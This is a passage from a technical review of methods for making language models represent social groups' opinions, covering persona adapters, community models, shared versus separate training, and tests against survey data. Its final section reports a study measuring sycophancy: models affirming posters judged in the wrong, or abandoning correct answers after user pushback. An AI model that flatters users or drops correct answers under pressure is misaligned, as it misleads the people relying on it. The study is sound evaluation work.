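2. For tone and length, a second model reads a description of the persona and explains what to change in the answer. In tutoring, the simulated student's next reply takes the place of this criticism.
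3. The frozen base model, given the description and the feedback, computes a probability for each possible next token at every point in the answer.
4. Training moves the adapter's probabilities toward those. It skips answers that needed no correction.

The finished adapters need no description of the persona in the prompt. With a model as judge, they won 61.7% of comparisons with ordinary persona prompting that used the same router, counting ties as half a win. They won 59.6% against adapters trained almost identically but without feedback on individual answers. If the method were applied to social groups, the results would depend heavily on who gives the feedback. If a model judges whether an answer is conservative enough, the adapter will learn that model's portrayal of conservatives. The feedback would have to come from members of the group, which the study didn't test.

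Because an adapter is a set of numbers added to the base weights, a developer can also add several at once. If $\Delta W_k$ is the product $BA$ for persona $k$, the combined weights are

$$W = W_0 + \sum_k w_k \Delta W_k$$

where the developer chooses each $w_k$. A plain average of "warm" and "concise" gives each a weight of ½. Shen and colleagues did better by also subtracting the opposites. At one possible setting, "warm" and "concise" each have a weight of ¾, while "impersonal" and "thorough" each have −¼.

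The results varied by mixture. The judge preferred the warm and concise mixture to the warm adapter alone 89% of the time, and to the concise adapter alone 72% of the time. It preferred the warm and thorough mixture to the warm adapter 81% of the time, but to the thorough adapter only 47%. The impersonal and concise mixture did about as well as either of its adapters alone.

Adding OpinionGPT's "conservative" and "German" corrections to get a "conservative German" assumes that being conservative changes a German's answers in the same way as it changes an American's, which is false for gun laws. The subtraction is also awkward, since "German" has no opposite to subtract.

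Averaging two adapters' answers differs from averaging their weights. Suppose one adapter predicts that 76% of its group see a link between legal gun access and violence, and another predicts 39% for its group. Averaging their answer probabilities equally gives 57.5%, the right figure for a population split equally between the two groups. Averaging their weights produces a new model, which could predict a different figure. This model is meant to imitate a person who belongs to both groups, and only data from such people can show whether it does.

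### Community models with an aggregator

Developers can separate groups further by training the adapters on a different model from the one that gives the final answer. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) used low-rank adapters to train six small "community models" from Mistral-7B, and had a larger main model use their output. They trained one model on news and another on social media for each of the left-wing, centrist and right-wing communities. The main model's weights never change, so the main model can be a commercial one that only its owner can train.

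The community models first write comments on the user's question. The main model then handles the comments in one of three ways, depending on the aim:

- For an Overton-pluralistic answer, it summarises all the comments in one reply.
- For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested group and answers on that basis.
- For distributional pluralism, it computes answer probabilities once for each comment, and the software averages them, weighted by each community's share of the population.

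Feng and colleagues tested the second way on OpinionQA by counting how often the model's top answer matched the named group's most common answer. The table gives average accuracy in percent for two post-trained main models.

| System | Llama 2 13B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 44.8 | 53.1 |
| Main model told to reflect diverse views | 45.6 | 48.9 |
| Router picks one community model to comment | 40.3 | 46.0 |
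| All six comment, then the main model picks one | 50.8 | 56.4 |

Picking a community before reading any comments made both models less accurate than using no community models. The last two rows use the same community models, so the difference between them is probably due to how and when the system chooses. Routing did slightly help the base versions of the two models, which were less accurate to begin with.

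The design's weak point is the main model, which can drop or rewrite the communities' comments. On average, only 51.2% of the comments were reflected anywhere in the final answers, and 33.8% of the sentences in those answers came from none of the comments. Feng and colleagues call the main models generally faithful to the comments, which seems generous given how many were left out.

Separate models make it easy to add a community later. Adding a model trained on texts about Asian cultures brought the system's answers closer to survey results from Japan and India, and adding one for African cultures did the same for Nigeria and Kenya. The average error fell by 5.2% and 6.7%, respectively, while the fit for other countries stayed about the same. But when Feng and colleagues added a full set of models for the continents, the answers matched American survey data less well. A larger pool of models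 gives the main model more chances to pick the wrong comment.

The system also must run six extra models for every question. Feng and colleagues consider this acceptable if the main model is far larger than the others. Still, the Demographic Pluralism method, which requires no training, later had a lower error than this system on international surveys.

### Why shared weights might mix groups up

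The main argument for separate adapters is that groups interfere with each other when they share weights. Suppose training on a conservative's answer raises a certain weight, and training on a liberal's answer to the same question lowers it by the same amount. In shared training the two changes cancel, and the model learns an average that fits neither group. *CuMA* (2026) calls this "mean collapse" and argues that any method with one shared set of weights, including a single shared adapter, is prone to it. It proposes a mixture of adapters, with a router that uses a person's demographic profile.

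Naming the group in the prompt weakens this argument. The name changes each layer's input, so the same weights can produce different answers for different groups. Interference then depends on how much of the difference between groups the model can learn to associate with their names. The argument also omits what the model can learn about one group from the other groups' data. Available experiments give conflicting results on whether this benefit is larger than the interference.

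### OpinionGPT's change of design

Haller and colleagues switched to adapters in OpinionGPT, but the effect is hard to isolate because the base model and its size changed too. The first version was a fully fine-tuned Llama 1 with 7 billion weights, and the second used eleven low-rank adapters on Llama 2 with 13 billion weights.

The model's size, its generation, the training method (all weights or a low-rank adapter) and the separation of the groups all changed at once. A larger and newer model might have kept the groups apart in shared weights too. Haller and colleagues also had no score for overlap, and compared the versions by reading the versions' answers to questions the researchers had written themselves.

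The final version's prompt still includes the forum's name so that the model doesn't fall back on what it learned in pre-training. Running the conservative adapter with the liberal forum's name would show how much the adapter and the name each contribute.

Separate adapters also can't prevent leakage that comes from the training text, as with the woman who turns out to be Australian.

### Nine models or one in CultureLLM

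Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) compare the two approaches more directly in *CultureLLM*. They started from 50 questions in the World Values Survey and used the average answer for each of nine cultures, which they defined by language. The Arabic answers, for instance, came from Jordan and Iraq. They then used GPT-4 to reword the questions, producing more examples with the same answers. They trained nine models on these data, one per culture, and a unified model on all nine sets. The unified model's prompts identified the culture with a line such as "You are an Arabic chatbot that knows Arabic very well".

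With GPT-3.5 as the base, the nine culture-specific models scored 8.1% higher on average than GPT-3.5 itself, and the unified model scored more than 4% higher. Li, Sitaram and colleagues suggest that data from different cultures may become intertwined in one model. They repeated the comparison with low-rank adapters on Llama 2 70B. The scores below are averages over each culture's tests, and a perfect score is 1.

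| Model | Average | Arabic | Bengali | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 | 0.391 | 0.485 | 0.320 | 0.411 | 0.386 |
| Unified model | 0.400 | 0.491 | 0.321 | 0.421 | 0.386 |
| Specific models | 0.409 | 0.505 | 0.340 | 0.421 | 0.390 |

The specific models performed best in all nine cultures, though in English the difference was only 0.0003. The unified model achieved about half the total gain, as it had with GPT-3.5. These results are the most consistent evidence for separate training.

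It is weaker evidence about group viewpoints, because the tests barely measure opinions. Most of the 59 test sets ask whether a text is offensive, hateful or spam. Culture affects what people find offensive, but a model can also improve on such tests by learning to give a short, definite answer. One of the test sets for Korean culture consists of English posts from Reddit. The differences on Llama 2 are only about 0.01, and the results table doesn't show how much the scores vary between training runs.

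### Checking CultureManager's evidence of interference

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared separate and pooled training on World Values Survey data for five cultures, first with the 50 plain questions and then with augmented data that add reworded versions, as in CultureLLM. They repeated each training run five times, so readers can see how much the scores vary. They tested the models on two tasks for each culture, such as detecting hate speech in Arabic or spam in Turkish, and on CulturalBench, where models judge whether statements about life in a country are true. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

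| Test | Plain, separate | Plain, pooled | Augmented, separate | Augmented, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic tasks | 43.0 | 37.6 | 49.7 | 56.6 |
| Bengali tasks | 49.2 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 49.3 |
| Chinese tasks | 23.0 | 23.6 | 31.8 | 36.4 |
| Spanish tasks | 49.8 | 45.4 | 53.4 | 50.6 |
| Turkish tasks | 52.6 | 44.5 | 58.5 | 57.9 |
| Facts about China | 42.5 | 44.0 | 47.6 | 53.3 |
| Facts about Germany | 45.5 | 45.1 | 59.2 | 52.4 |
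| Facts about South Korea | 49.2 | 47.1 | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Facts about Spain | 48.8 | 64.4 | 65.4 | 68.2 |
| Facts about Turkey | 50.1 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 49.3 |
| Average | 45.4 | 44.8 | 50.5 | 52.1 |

With plain data, separate training wins seven of the ten comparisons. With augmented data, pooled training wins six. Counting each culture's two tasks separately gives 15 comparisons, of which separate training wins ten with plain data and pooled training wins eight with augmented data. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the results confirm interference between cultures, because adding other cultures' data doesn't always help. The table doesn't support this conclusion. If each comparison were a coin flip, one method would win at least seven of ten about a third of the time, and the average advantage of separate training with plain data is only half a point.

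The augmented data contain the same conflicting answers as the plain data, attached to reworded questions. If the conflicts were what harmed the pooled model trained on plain data, they should also have harmed the one trained on augmented data, but on average that model did better than the separate ones.

Some of the largest differences are also unreliable. On Arabic hate speech with augmented data, the pooled model scored 44.5 and the separate one 35.9. But the pooled score had a standard deviation of 14 points across the five runs, so the 8.6-point difference is only about 1.3 times its standard error. On Chinese gender bias, the standard deviations were 15 points for the pooled model and 12 for the separate one.

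The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of sharing weights from the effect of more training, because the pooled models were trained on all five cultures' data and so on several times as many examples in total. The test prompts printed in the paper don't name a culture, so a pooled model has to infer it from the text. This makes the comparison a poor test of shared models whose input specifies whose view to give.

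CultureManager usually scored higher than all of these models, but it used different training data. GPT-4o turned web search results into about 1,000 examples per culture in the format of the test tasks. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues pooled these examples in one model, performance fell more than it had with the survey data. They attribute the larger drop to the variety of task formats. If so, the extra drop comes from interference between tasks, such as finding spam and finding hate speech, and doesn't show that the cultures' values interfere.

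### Cases where sharing did as well or better

*PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) compared the two approaches on questions about values in Chinese, Indonesian and Sinhala (spoken in Sri Lanka). A single shared adapter answered 79.6% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 77.0% for separate adapters for each language. Sharing barely changed accuracy for Chinese (from 78.8% to 78.5%), but raised it from 68.7% to 71.5% for Indonesian and from 83.4% to 89.0% for Sinhala. These results are consistent with the smaller languages benefiting from what the model learns from the others, but three languages are too few to establish this.

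Thakur, Agrawal and Mukund (2025), in *Personas within Parameters*, grouped people by taste instead of identity. They had GPT-4o write profiles of 200 users of a film-rating website from their past ratings, then sorted the profiles into four clusters. They trained one adapter per cluster on a small model, Phi-3-Mini, and compared the results with those of a single adapter for everyone. The table shows the typical error in predicting a rating from 1 to 5 stars, where lower is better.

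| Training | Profile only | Profile and a similar past rating |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter, about 2,100 examples | 1.180 | 1.337 |
| One adapter, about 5,200 examples | 1.312 | 1.150 |
| Four cluster adapters | 1.292 | 1.171 |

Thakur and colleagues conclude that an adapter per cluster is significantly better than a single adapter, but in both columns the cluster adapters did better than one of the single adapters and worse than the other. With profiles only, more data made the single adapter worse, which suggests that much of the variation is noise. Llama 3 8B, a larger model not trained on the ratings, had an error of 1.158 with profiles only, lower than either result for the cluster adapters.

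The test also put the single adapter at a disadvantage it wouldn't have in real use. The smallest cluster had about 2,100 examples and the largest about 5,200, so the four together had at least 11,500. The single adapter was never trained on more than half of them, but a developer who chose shared training would use them all.

None of these studies clearly isolates the effect of training a separate adapter for each group. A clear test would train the separate and shared versions on the same base model and the same examples, with the group's name in every prompt, and repeat each run several times. Both versions should also have the same number of trained weights. Eleven rank-16 adapters have as many weights as one rank-176 adapter, so giving the shared model a single rank-16 adapter puts it at a disadvantage. Shen and colleagues, who argue for separate adapters, say that earlier work leaves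 open when they are preferable to a shared conditional model. Their own experiments don't answer this question, because every trained alternative they tested also had one adapter per persona.

### Choosing between them

Since neither approach has a proven advantage in accuracy, practical differences should matter more. Removing a group from a set of adapters means deleting one file and taking the group off the router's list, and the other groups' answers don't change. In a shared model, the group's examples have changed weights that every other group uses, so the only sure way to remove their influence is to retrain without them. Even then, the base model can imitate the group from a written prompt.

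A shared model is better suited to unplanned requests because users can name new groups, as in the SubPOP tests. A developer can also combine the approaches by training one adapter on everyone's data and then a smaller one for each group on top of it. Shen and colleagues mention two earlier systems, PROPER and CARD, that divide the work in a similar way between groups and individual users.

| Consideration | Favours separate adapters | Favours a shared model |
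|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | A short list, such as the parties in a parliament, that someone can test one by one | Dozens of overlapping groups, which would need many training runs and a reliable router |
| Data per group | Thousands of examples for every group | Some groups with few examples, which can benefit from the others' data |
| Unseen or combined groups | Users ask only for groups on the list | Users ask for new groups or for combinations such as conservative Germans, though the answers still need checking against real people |
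| Cost of leakage | High, for example when one party's promise could appear under another party's name | Low, for example when testing the wording of a questionnaire |
| Removing a group | Members may withdraw their data or object to being represented | The list is stable, or retraining is cheap |

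## Testing whether the model represents the group

A developer who has prompted or trained a model to answer as a group still has to test whether its answers resemble the group's. Some tests are much easier to pass than others, and this table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What the tester compares | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | The model's top answer to each question and the group's | A 55–45 split that the model turns into 100–0 |
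| Proportions | The share of replies behind each answer | Many small errors that all make the group look more united |
| Spread | How much the answers vary within the group | The right opinions in the wrong combinations |
| Links between questions | Which opinions go together | Opinions in words that no member would use |
| Recognition | Members' own judgments of free-form answers | A minority view that the model gives far too often |

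A model that passes a stronger test still needs to be given the weaker ones. For example, members might recognise every answer as something one of them would say, even if nine out of ten answers express an opinion that few members hold.

### Commonest answers and proportions

A model can match a group's most common answers by learning only which side is larger. On the harbour road question, a model that always favours closing the road gets full marks, although 45 of the 100 members disagree. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) had 16 models predict 10,000 answers that people in 12 countries gave to the World Values Survey. A rule that gives the most common answer to each question got 52.6% right, about the same as GPT-4o. A rule that gives each country's most common answer got 63.2% right, more than any of the 16 models, even though it portrays every country as unanimous.

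To compare proportions, a tester measures how far the model's shares for each answer are from the group's, for instance with the Wasserstein distance. Pooling several groups can hide errors. On Pew's question about legal gun access, the real figures are 76% for Democrats and 39% for Republicans. A model that predicts 95% and 20% is off by 19 points for each party, but its average across the two parties matches the real average of 57.5%.

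*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found a similar pattern in four Claude and Llama models. When asked for the probability of each answer, the models nearly matched the overall distribution of Americans' answers in the General Social Survey, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.011–0.023 (0 is a perfect match). But they exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers. A campaign that used the models to find the group with the most extreme attitude would have picked the wrong group in about half of the American cases.

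A good score for a whole population is weak evidence that a model represents any one group accurately. *SimBench* (2025) finds that models are generally less accurate when they simulate a specific demographic group than when they simulate the general population. The comparison used questions on which groups differ most, so the drop is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

### Spread within the group

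A model that matched every proportion exactly would also have the right spread, but in practice no model matches them all exactly. Training can bring the proportions closer to the real ones while making the group look more united than it is.

To measure spread, a tester numbers the answers along the scale and compares the standard deviations of the group's answers and the model's predictions. In the earlier example, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the group chose the four answers, and the model predicted 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%. With the answers numbered 1 to 4, the standard deviation is 1.00 for the group and 0.80 for the model, so the model's spread is 80% of the group's.

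Ziaei trained Tulu 3 70B, an open-weight model, on preference pairs from 15 survey questions and tested it on six others. Its accuracy in predicting individual answers rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, and the average Wasserstein distance to the real distributions fell from 0.69 to 0.55 steps. But the spread of its answers also fell, from 64% to 50% of the human level. It kept 70–87% of the spread in the five Western countries but only 11% in Nigeria. When asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10, the trained model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, while the average answer among Kenyans was 3.4.

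Some of this loss comes from taking only the most likely answer for each persona. A short profile can't determine a person's opinion, so Ziaei estimates that even the best possible guesser would show only about 31% of the real spread. But Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya fell below that level. Sampling answers from the model's own probabilities raised the overall figure only from 50% to 51%, so the model must have been putting nearly all its probability on one answer. Each country's figure comes from at most six questions, so the ranking of countries is less certain than the overall loss.

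More spread than humans show isn't always a problem. Tulu's base model had 122% of the human spread, and it still came closer to the real distributions than any other model in the study.

Combining several models doesn't reliably supply the missing variety either. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found that models answered psychological questionnaires more alike when told to answer as humans would, with the variance between models falling by about 61%.

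### Opinions that go together

Suppose the residents' association also asks its 100 members whether the town should add a bus route. In all, 55 want the harbour road closed and 60 want the bus route. Both models in this table match those totals exactly.

| Answers to the two questions | Members | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the road, add the bus | 50 | 33 | 55 |
| Close the road, no bus | 5 | 22 | 0 |
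| Keep the road open, add the bus | 10 | 27 | 5 |
| Keep the road open, no bus | 35 | 18 | 40 |
| **Total for closing the road** | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| **Total for the bus** | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **Correlation between the answers** | 0.70 | 0 | 0.90 |

Most members want both changes or neither. Model A's answers to the two questions are unrelated, while Model B's are too closely linked. If the council wants to know how many people would accept the closure without a bus, Model A gives 22 and Model B gives none. The real number is 5.

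Model A's error is easy to produce because testers often ask each question in a new conversation. If the prompt contains only the group's name, nothing connects one simulated person's answers to each other. Model B's error appears when a prompt describes each person to the model by party and ideology, and those labels alone determine its answers.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* found both errors in American surveys. With personas of the second kind, opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in people. The study also tested a program with no language model that drew each answer at random from the real percentages for that person's party. On one survey, its correlations between issues were about half as strong as people's, so matching the percentages within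 each party is not enough to reproduce the correlations between people's opinions.

Personas that answer partly at random can also improve a model's score, because randomness shrinks correlations that were too strong toward zero. Asking each question twice reveals this randomness, as it did for the Qwen personas with backstories.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models on questionnaires, including two about work. The best model scored 0.81 for matching the correlations between questions, while a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical method without a language model, scored 0.95. The models' correlations were too strong, which the paper attributes to the small spread in their answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because shrinking every answer toward the average by the same proportion leaves correlations unchanged. Correlations rise when a model leaves out the ways a person's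 answer to one question differs from what their other answers would suggest.

A simpler check is to count the distinct combinations of answers. In *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025), a model that had not been fine-tuned produced only 19 combinations of beliefs in 929 simulations, compared with 340 in the human data. Fine-tuning on a small number of real responses restored much of the variety.

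### Adapters and persona prompting on the World Values Survey

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared adapters with persona prompting on proportions, spread and correlations. It used 193 questions from the World Values Survey and a version of OpinionGPT built on the small model Phi-3 Mini. The ten groups were men, women, people over 30, old people, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, Middle Easterners, liberals and conservatives.

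Williams and colleagues drew 500 answers to every question from each version of the model. For each group, one version had the group's adapter and another had a prompt to answer as, for example, "a person born and raised in the Federal Republic of Germany". A third version had neither.

The adapters brought the proportions closer to the real ones for all ten groups, and prompting did so for every group except liberals. The adapters came closer than prompting for eight of the ten groups, but their advantage was modest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance from the real proportions was 0.198 for the adapters and 0.219 for prompting.

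The unprompted model's answers already varied too little, and prompting reduced their spread further. When prompted as a liberal, the model gave the same answer all 500 times on 17 questions, compared with 6 for the liberal adapter. The adapters increased the spread, often beyond the human level, which overstates how much members of a group disagree. The exceptions were liberals and conservatives, for whom every version's answers varied too little. Making the model's word choice more random increased the variety, but prompted answers stayed too uniform at every setting.

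For the correlations, Williams and colleagues couldn't follow one simulated person from question to question, because the model answered each question separately. They worked with group averages instead:

1. They calculated each group's average answer to each of the 175 questions with ordered answers, which gave ten numbers per question.
2. For every pair of questions, they calculated the correlation between the two sets of ten numbers. A high correlation means that groups with high averages on one question also have high averages on the other.
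3. They did this for the real respondents, for the adapters and for prompting, with 15,225 pairs each time.
4. They measured how well each method's correlations matched the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

They also averaged the questions within each of 12 topics, such as religious values and migration, and repeated the comparison on the topics.

| Compared with the real correlations | Questions | Topics |
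|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Real averages in shuffled order | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| Human ceiling (two halves of the respondents) | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Prompting did better than the adapters, but both were far below the ceiling. On single questions, though, the adapters did slightly better on one of the two measures, with a typical error in the size of a correlation of 0.638, compared with 0.679 for prompting. Across topics, prompting did better on both.

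Williams and colleagues suggest that separate adapters diverge because each is trained only on its own group's posts. If the German adapter gives slightly high ratings on every scale, its answers can still be close to Germans' answers on each question, but Germans' position relative to other groups will be wrong throughout. Prompted personas all use the same weights, so a general tendency toward high ratings would affect every group and preserve their order.

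The study doesn't test this explanation, and others are possible. The share of unusable replies ranged from 5.5% for the male adapter to 14.4% for the liberal one, compared with 5–6% for every prompted persona. These uneven losses could also change the order of the groups. The adapters also ran without the forum names that Haller and colleagues had used in OpinionGPT's prompts. A better test would be to train one shared conditional model on the same Reddit posts and check whether its correlations were closer to the real ones.

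The results come from one small model, and each correlation is based on only ten averages, so it has to exceed about 0.63 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The groups also overlap, since a 50-year-old German woman belongs to the German, female and old groups. The human ceiling is near 1, which means the averages barely change when half the respondents are left out, but ten other groups might still give a different pattern. Correlations between group averages also can't show whether one person's opinions fit together, which is the subject of the harbour-road table.

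The adapters also match the survey groups only loosely. The survey's "conservatives" are people anywhere in the world who placed themselves at 8, 9 or 10 on a left–right scale, while the conservative adapter learned from an English-language forum that probably centres on American politics. When Williams and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the average answer moved by 13–30% of the scale's length, depending on the group and method. A tester should therefore vary the order before treating a difference between groups as a difference of opinion.

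### Ceilings, baselines and new questions

To interpret a score, a tester needs to know what a perfect model and a useless one would get. The SubPOP tests used the human floor as the perfect model's score. A tester can also estimate this score by splitting the real respondents into two random halves and scoring one half against the other.

In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 play each of the 1,271 people who answered the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey, using each person's profile and earlier answers. The model predicted the answers to 22 new questions for 2026, including how much groups would differ on each one. The table shows rank correlations, which measure how well two orderings of the questions agree.

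| Groups whose answers differ | One half of respondents against the other | Model against one half |
|---|---|---|
| City and county residents | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Black and White residents | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Conservatives and liberals | 0.35 | 0.03 |

The 0.51 for employment is about as good as the data allow, although it would look mediocre without the middle column. The 0.03 for ideology is a failure, but a less serious one than it seems, because most of the questions were about everyday matters such as local businesses and open windows. Conservatives and liberals barely differ on these, so even the human ordering is mostly noise.

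A shuffled baseline shows what a model would score with no knowledge of the links between questions. Williams and colleagues shuffled the ten group averages separately for each question, which kept each question's values but broke those links. The score fell to about zero, so prompting's 0.158, though low, reflects some real structure.

A simple statistical prediction is a tougher baseline. Chen and colleagues built a table that predicts a person's answer by looking up the most common answer among real people with the same demographic traits. They filled the table using half of the respondents and tested it on people from the other half. On the World Values Survey, the table predicted 38.8% of individual answers correctly, while the four language models predicted 17–28%. On the General Social Survey, the best language model only matched the table's 58.9%. A developer with such a table gains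 nothing from a language model when predicting individuals' answers to those questions.

The test questions also have to be new to the model. Even if they are kept out of the fine-tuning data, information about them can still reach the model in other ways. For example, Ziaei's personas described each respondent's values using two indices that the survey had calculated partly from two of the six test questions. This overlap needed checking, but leaving out those two questions didn't change the trade-off between accuracy and spread.

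Published survey results may also be in a model's pre-training data. Bafna and colleagues ruled this out by registering their predictions before the 2026 survey began. The model's ranking of the 22 questions by average answer had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.22 and 0.19 for two statistical baselines. This is good evidence that models can predict answers they were not trained on, at least when they are given detailed information about each respondent. Each prompt included the person's answers to 258 earlier questions, which is far more information than a group's name provides.

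Separate adapters also need a swap test to check that each one fits its own group better than another group. The distances in this invented example show how a partial check can mislead.

| Version | Distance to Germans' answers | Distance to Americans' answers |
|---|---|---|
| German adapter | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| American adapter | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The German adapter represents both Germans and Americans better than the American adapter does. The distances for the two correct pairings of adapter and group add up to 0.37, and so do the distances for the two swapped pairings, so the table gives no evidence that either adapter has learned anything specific to its group. Zhao and colleagues compare own-group and other-group scores on Pew questions.

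### Asking members of the group

Survey scores don't measure whether an answer sounds like something a member of the group would say. To test this, researchers can put an open question to the model and to real members, then show other members unlabelled pairs of answers, one from the model and one from a real member. If these judges pick the model's answer as more typical about half the time, they can't tell it from a real one. The test should also include some answers from a different group, since judges who accept those too aren't recognising anything specific to their own group.

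*Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) used a similar comparison for several online communities. Three experts on each community compared the model's response with one that a community member had written in the same context. For one Reddit community, agreement among the experts was only moderate, at 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Being an expert on a community also doesn't make someone a member of it. In *CommunityBench* (2026), annotators compared responses with a written profile of the community, judging stance, tone and relevance. This tests whether a response fits the profile, so a stereotyped response will score well if the profile contains the same stereotype.

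Members of a group and outsiders can judge the same text differently. *ModelCitizens* (2025) had both rate how harmful online comments were to particular groups. Outsiders were more likely than Black annotators to call comments aimed at Black people extremely harmful. A test that relies on outsiders' ratings could therefore reward a model for calling comments harmful more often than the group's members do.

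AI judges are cheaper than people but more reliable for some groups than for others. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), people from five African communities rated how well AI-generated stories fitted their culture. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.70 with the average Hausa rating, 0.51 with the Kikuyu one and 0.28 with the amaXhosa one. None of the five AI judges reliably tracked the amaXhosa ratings. A developer would have to collect ratings from a group's members before knowing whether an AI judge can stand in for them.

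The human raters also disagreed. Agreement was 0.81 among Hausa raters but only 0.33 among Xichangana raters. Low agreement can mean that the instructions were unclear or that members see their culture differently. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* warns against reducing such judgments to one score and recommends reporting their distribution, along with information about the judges. If 60% of members recognise an answer and 40% reject it, the tester should find out whether those who reject it are mostly younger or more religious, for example.

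Open-ended tests can also reveal faults that multiple-choice tests cannot. Participants in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) found a persona's facts largely accurate, but one objected that "everything is just so pleasant and nobody would say this." *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) compared models with people in Bangladesh and found the models less accurate on culturally specific questions. Human answers also got better ratings in every persona category.

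### Why a multiple-choice score may not carry over to conversation

A multiple-choice question gives the model a list of answers to choose from. In conversation, the model has to produce its own reply, which can vary in its content, in how strongly it is worded and in whether it takes a side at all, and the user may then argue back. Some training covers only multiple-choice questions. The SubPOP method, for instance, includes no examples of how members of a group explain themselves.

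*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) measured the effect of removing multiple-choice options. It asked Gemma 2 27B the same questions in eight languages and scored how consistent the answers were, correcting for chance agreement. The score was 0.581 with answer options and 0.237 when the model had to reply in a short phrase of its own. Training for consistency raised the scores to 0.658 and 0.283. The improvement carried over to open answers, but they remained far less consistent than the multiple-choice score suggested.

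A survey benchmark can also rank models differently from a test of how they write. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues put their adapted models into simulated social networks and trained a classifier to distinguish the resulting threads from human ones. On SimBench, the survey benchmark, where higher scores are better, the Qwen adapters averaged −26.87 and the Gemma adapters 1.78. Yet the classifier was right 95.3% of the time on Qwen's threads and 99.5% on Gemma's, so Qwen's writing was slightly harder to tell from people's. SimBench scores also didn't correspond to how the simulated users' opinions changed as they talked.

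Some evidence suggests that political differences found with set questions also appear in free text. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed models on an ideological scale using bills and Supreme Court cases, then tested them on 1,019 political conversations between real users and ChatGPT. The models differed ideologically there too. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) avoids set answers by comparing models' wording with that of Republican and Democratic legislators. But both studies concern the models' default lean, and a viewpoint that a model adopts on request may be less stable.

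A developer can test whether the model represents a group by asking it the same questions with and without answer options. People who don't know which group the model is representing match each open-ended reply to the closest option, or mark it as taking no position. The developer then compares the share of replies for each option, in both formats, with the group's real answers. Repeating the open-ended version after the user has objected once or twice would show whether the model keeps to the group's view or drifts toward the user's.

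## Checking what else the training changed

A model can pass every test of a group's opinions and still have changed in ways those tests don't cover. Suppose a news website trains a model on Republicans' answers to Pew questions. A reader asks it when a law came into force, gets the right year and writes back, "I don't think that's right." The training may have affected whether the model sticks to its answer, even though that has nothing to do with Republican opinion.

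This can happen because the same weights produce every answer. Training adjusts them to make the group's answers more likely, and nothing in the loss limits the effect to opinion questions. The model can pick up the tone of the training text along with its stances. It can also apply a stance to a new subject, for example by bringing a view about work and family into a quarrel over a lunch break. Some researchers also propose that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many characters and that later training makes some of them more likely, so training on one trait brings out other traits that tend to go with it.

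To detect such changes, a tester needs questions that mention no group. If the user writes "as a Republican, I think..." and the model agrees, the training may have made the model more agreeable in general, or the model may be responding to the label, as models without this training did in Törnberg and Schimmel's audit. If neither the question nor the instructions contain a label, the tester can much more easily attribute a difference from the original model to the training.

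### How the August 2026 study measured side effects

Zhao and colleagues looked for changes in sycophancy, because training on the answers a group prefers resembles training a model to tell people what they want to hear. They used three methods to adapt each of four models (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and two sizes of Qwen-2.5) to each of 13 American groups, which gave 156 versions. For two of the methods, they trained an adapter for each group on the same data, one by imitation and one with DPO, which trains on preference pairs. For the third, they added a line to the prompt. They compared each version with its original model on seven measures.

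| Measure | Test | What the score records |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts | How strongly the reply affirms the author |
| Indirectness | The same posts | How much the reply hedges |
| Framing | The same posts | How fully the reply accepts the author's account |
| Harmful capitulation | 1,002 factual questions | Accuracy lost when the user doubts the right answer or suggests a wrong one |
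| Belief sensitivity | The same questions | Average change in accuracy across those two cases and one where the user suggests the right answer |
| Correct answers abandoned | 1,000 questions, each followed by "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Share of questions on which a right answer becomes wrong |
| Accuracy drop | The same questions | Accuracy of the first answers minus accuracy of the final ones |

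The posts come from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Zhao and colleagues chose posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so a reply that affirms the poster gives unearned support. An AI judge filtered out posts that revealed the poster's group and later scored the replies. Three people who checked 120 of the remaining posts could still infer the poster's gender in 18% and marital status in another 18%. They could infer political leaning in only one post, so the political results are the least affected by such clues.

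The prompting results are weak evidence about persona prompting in the usual sense, because the added line tells the model that the user belongs to the group instead of asking the model to answer as a member. The line therefore tests how a model adapts to an audience.

### Whether each version learned its own group's answers

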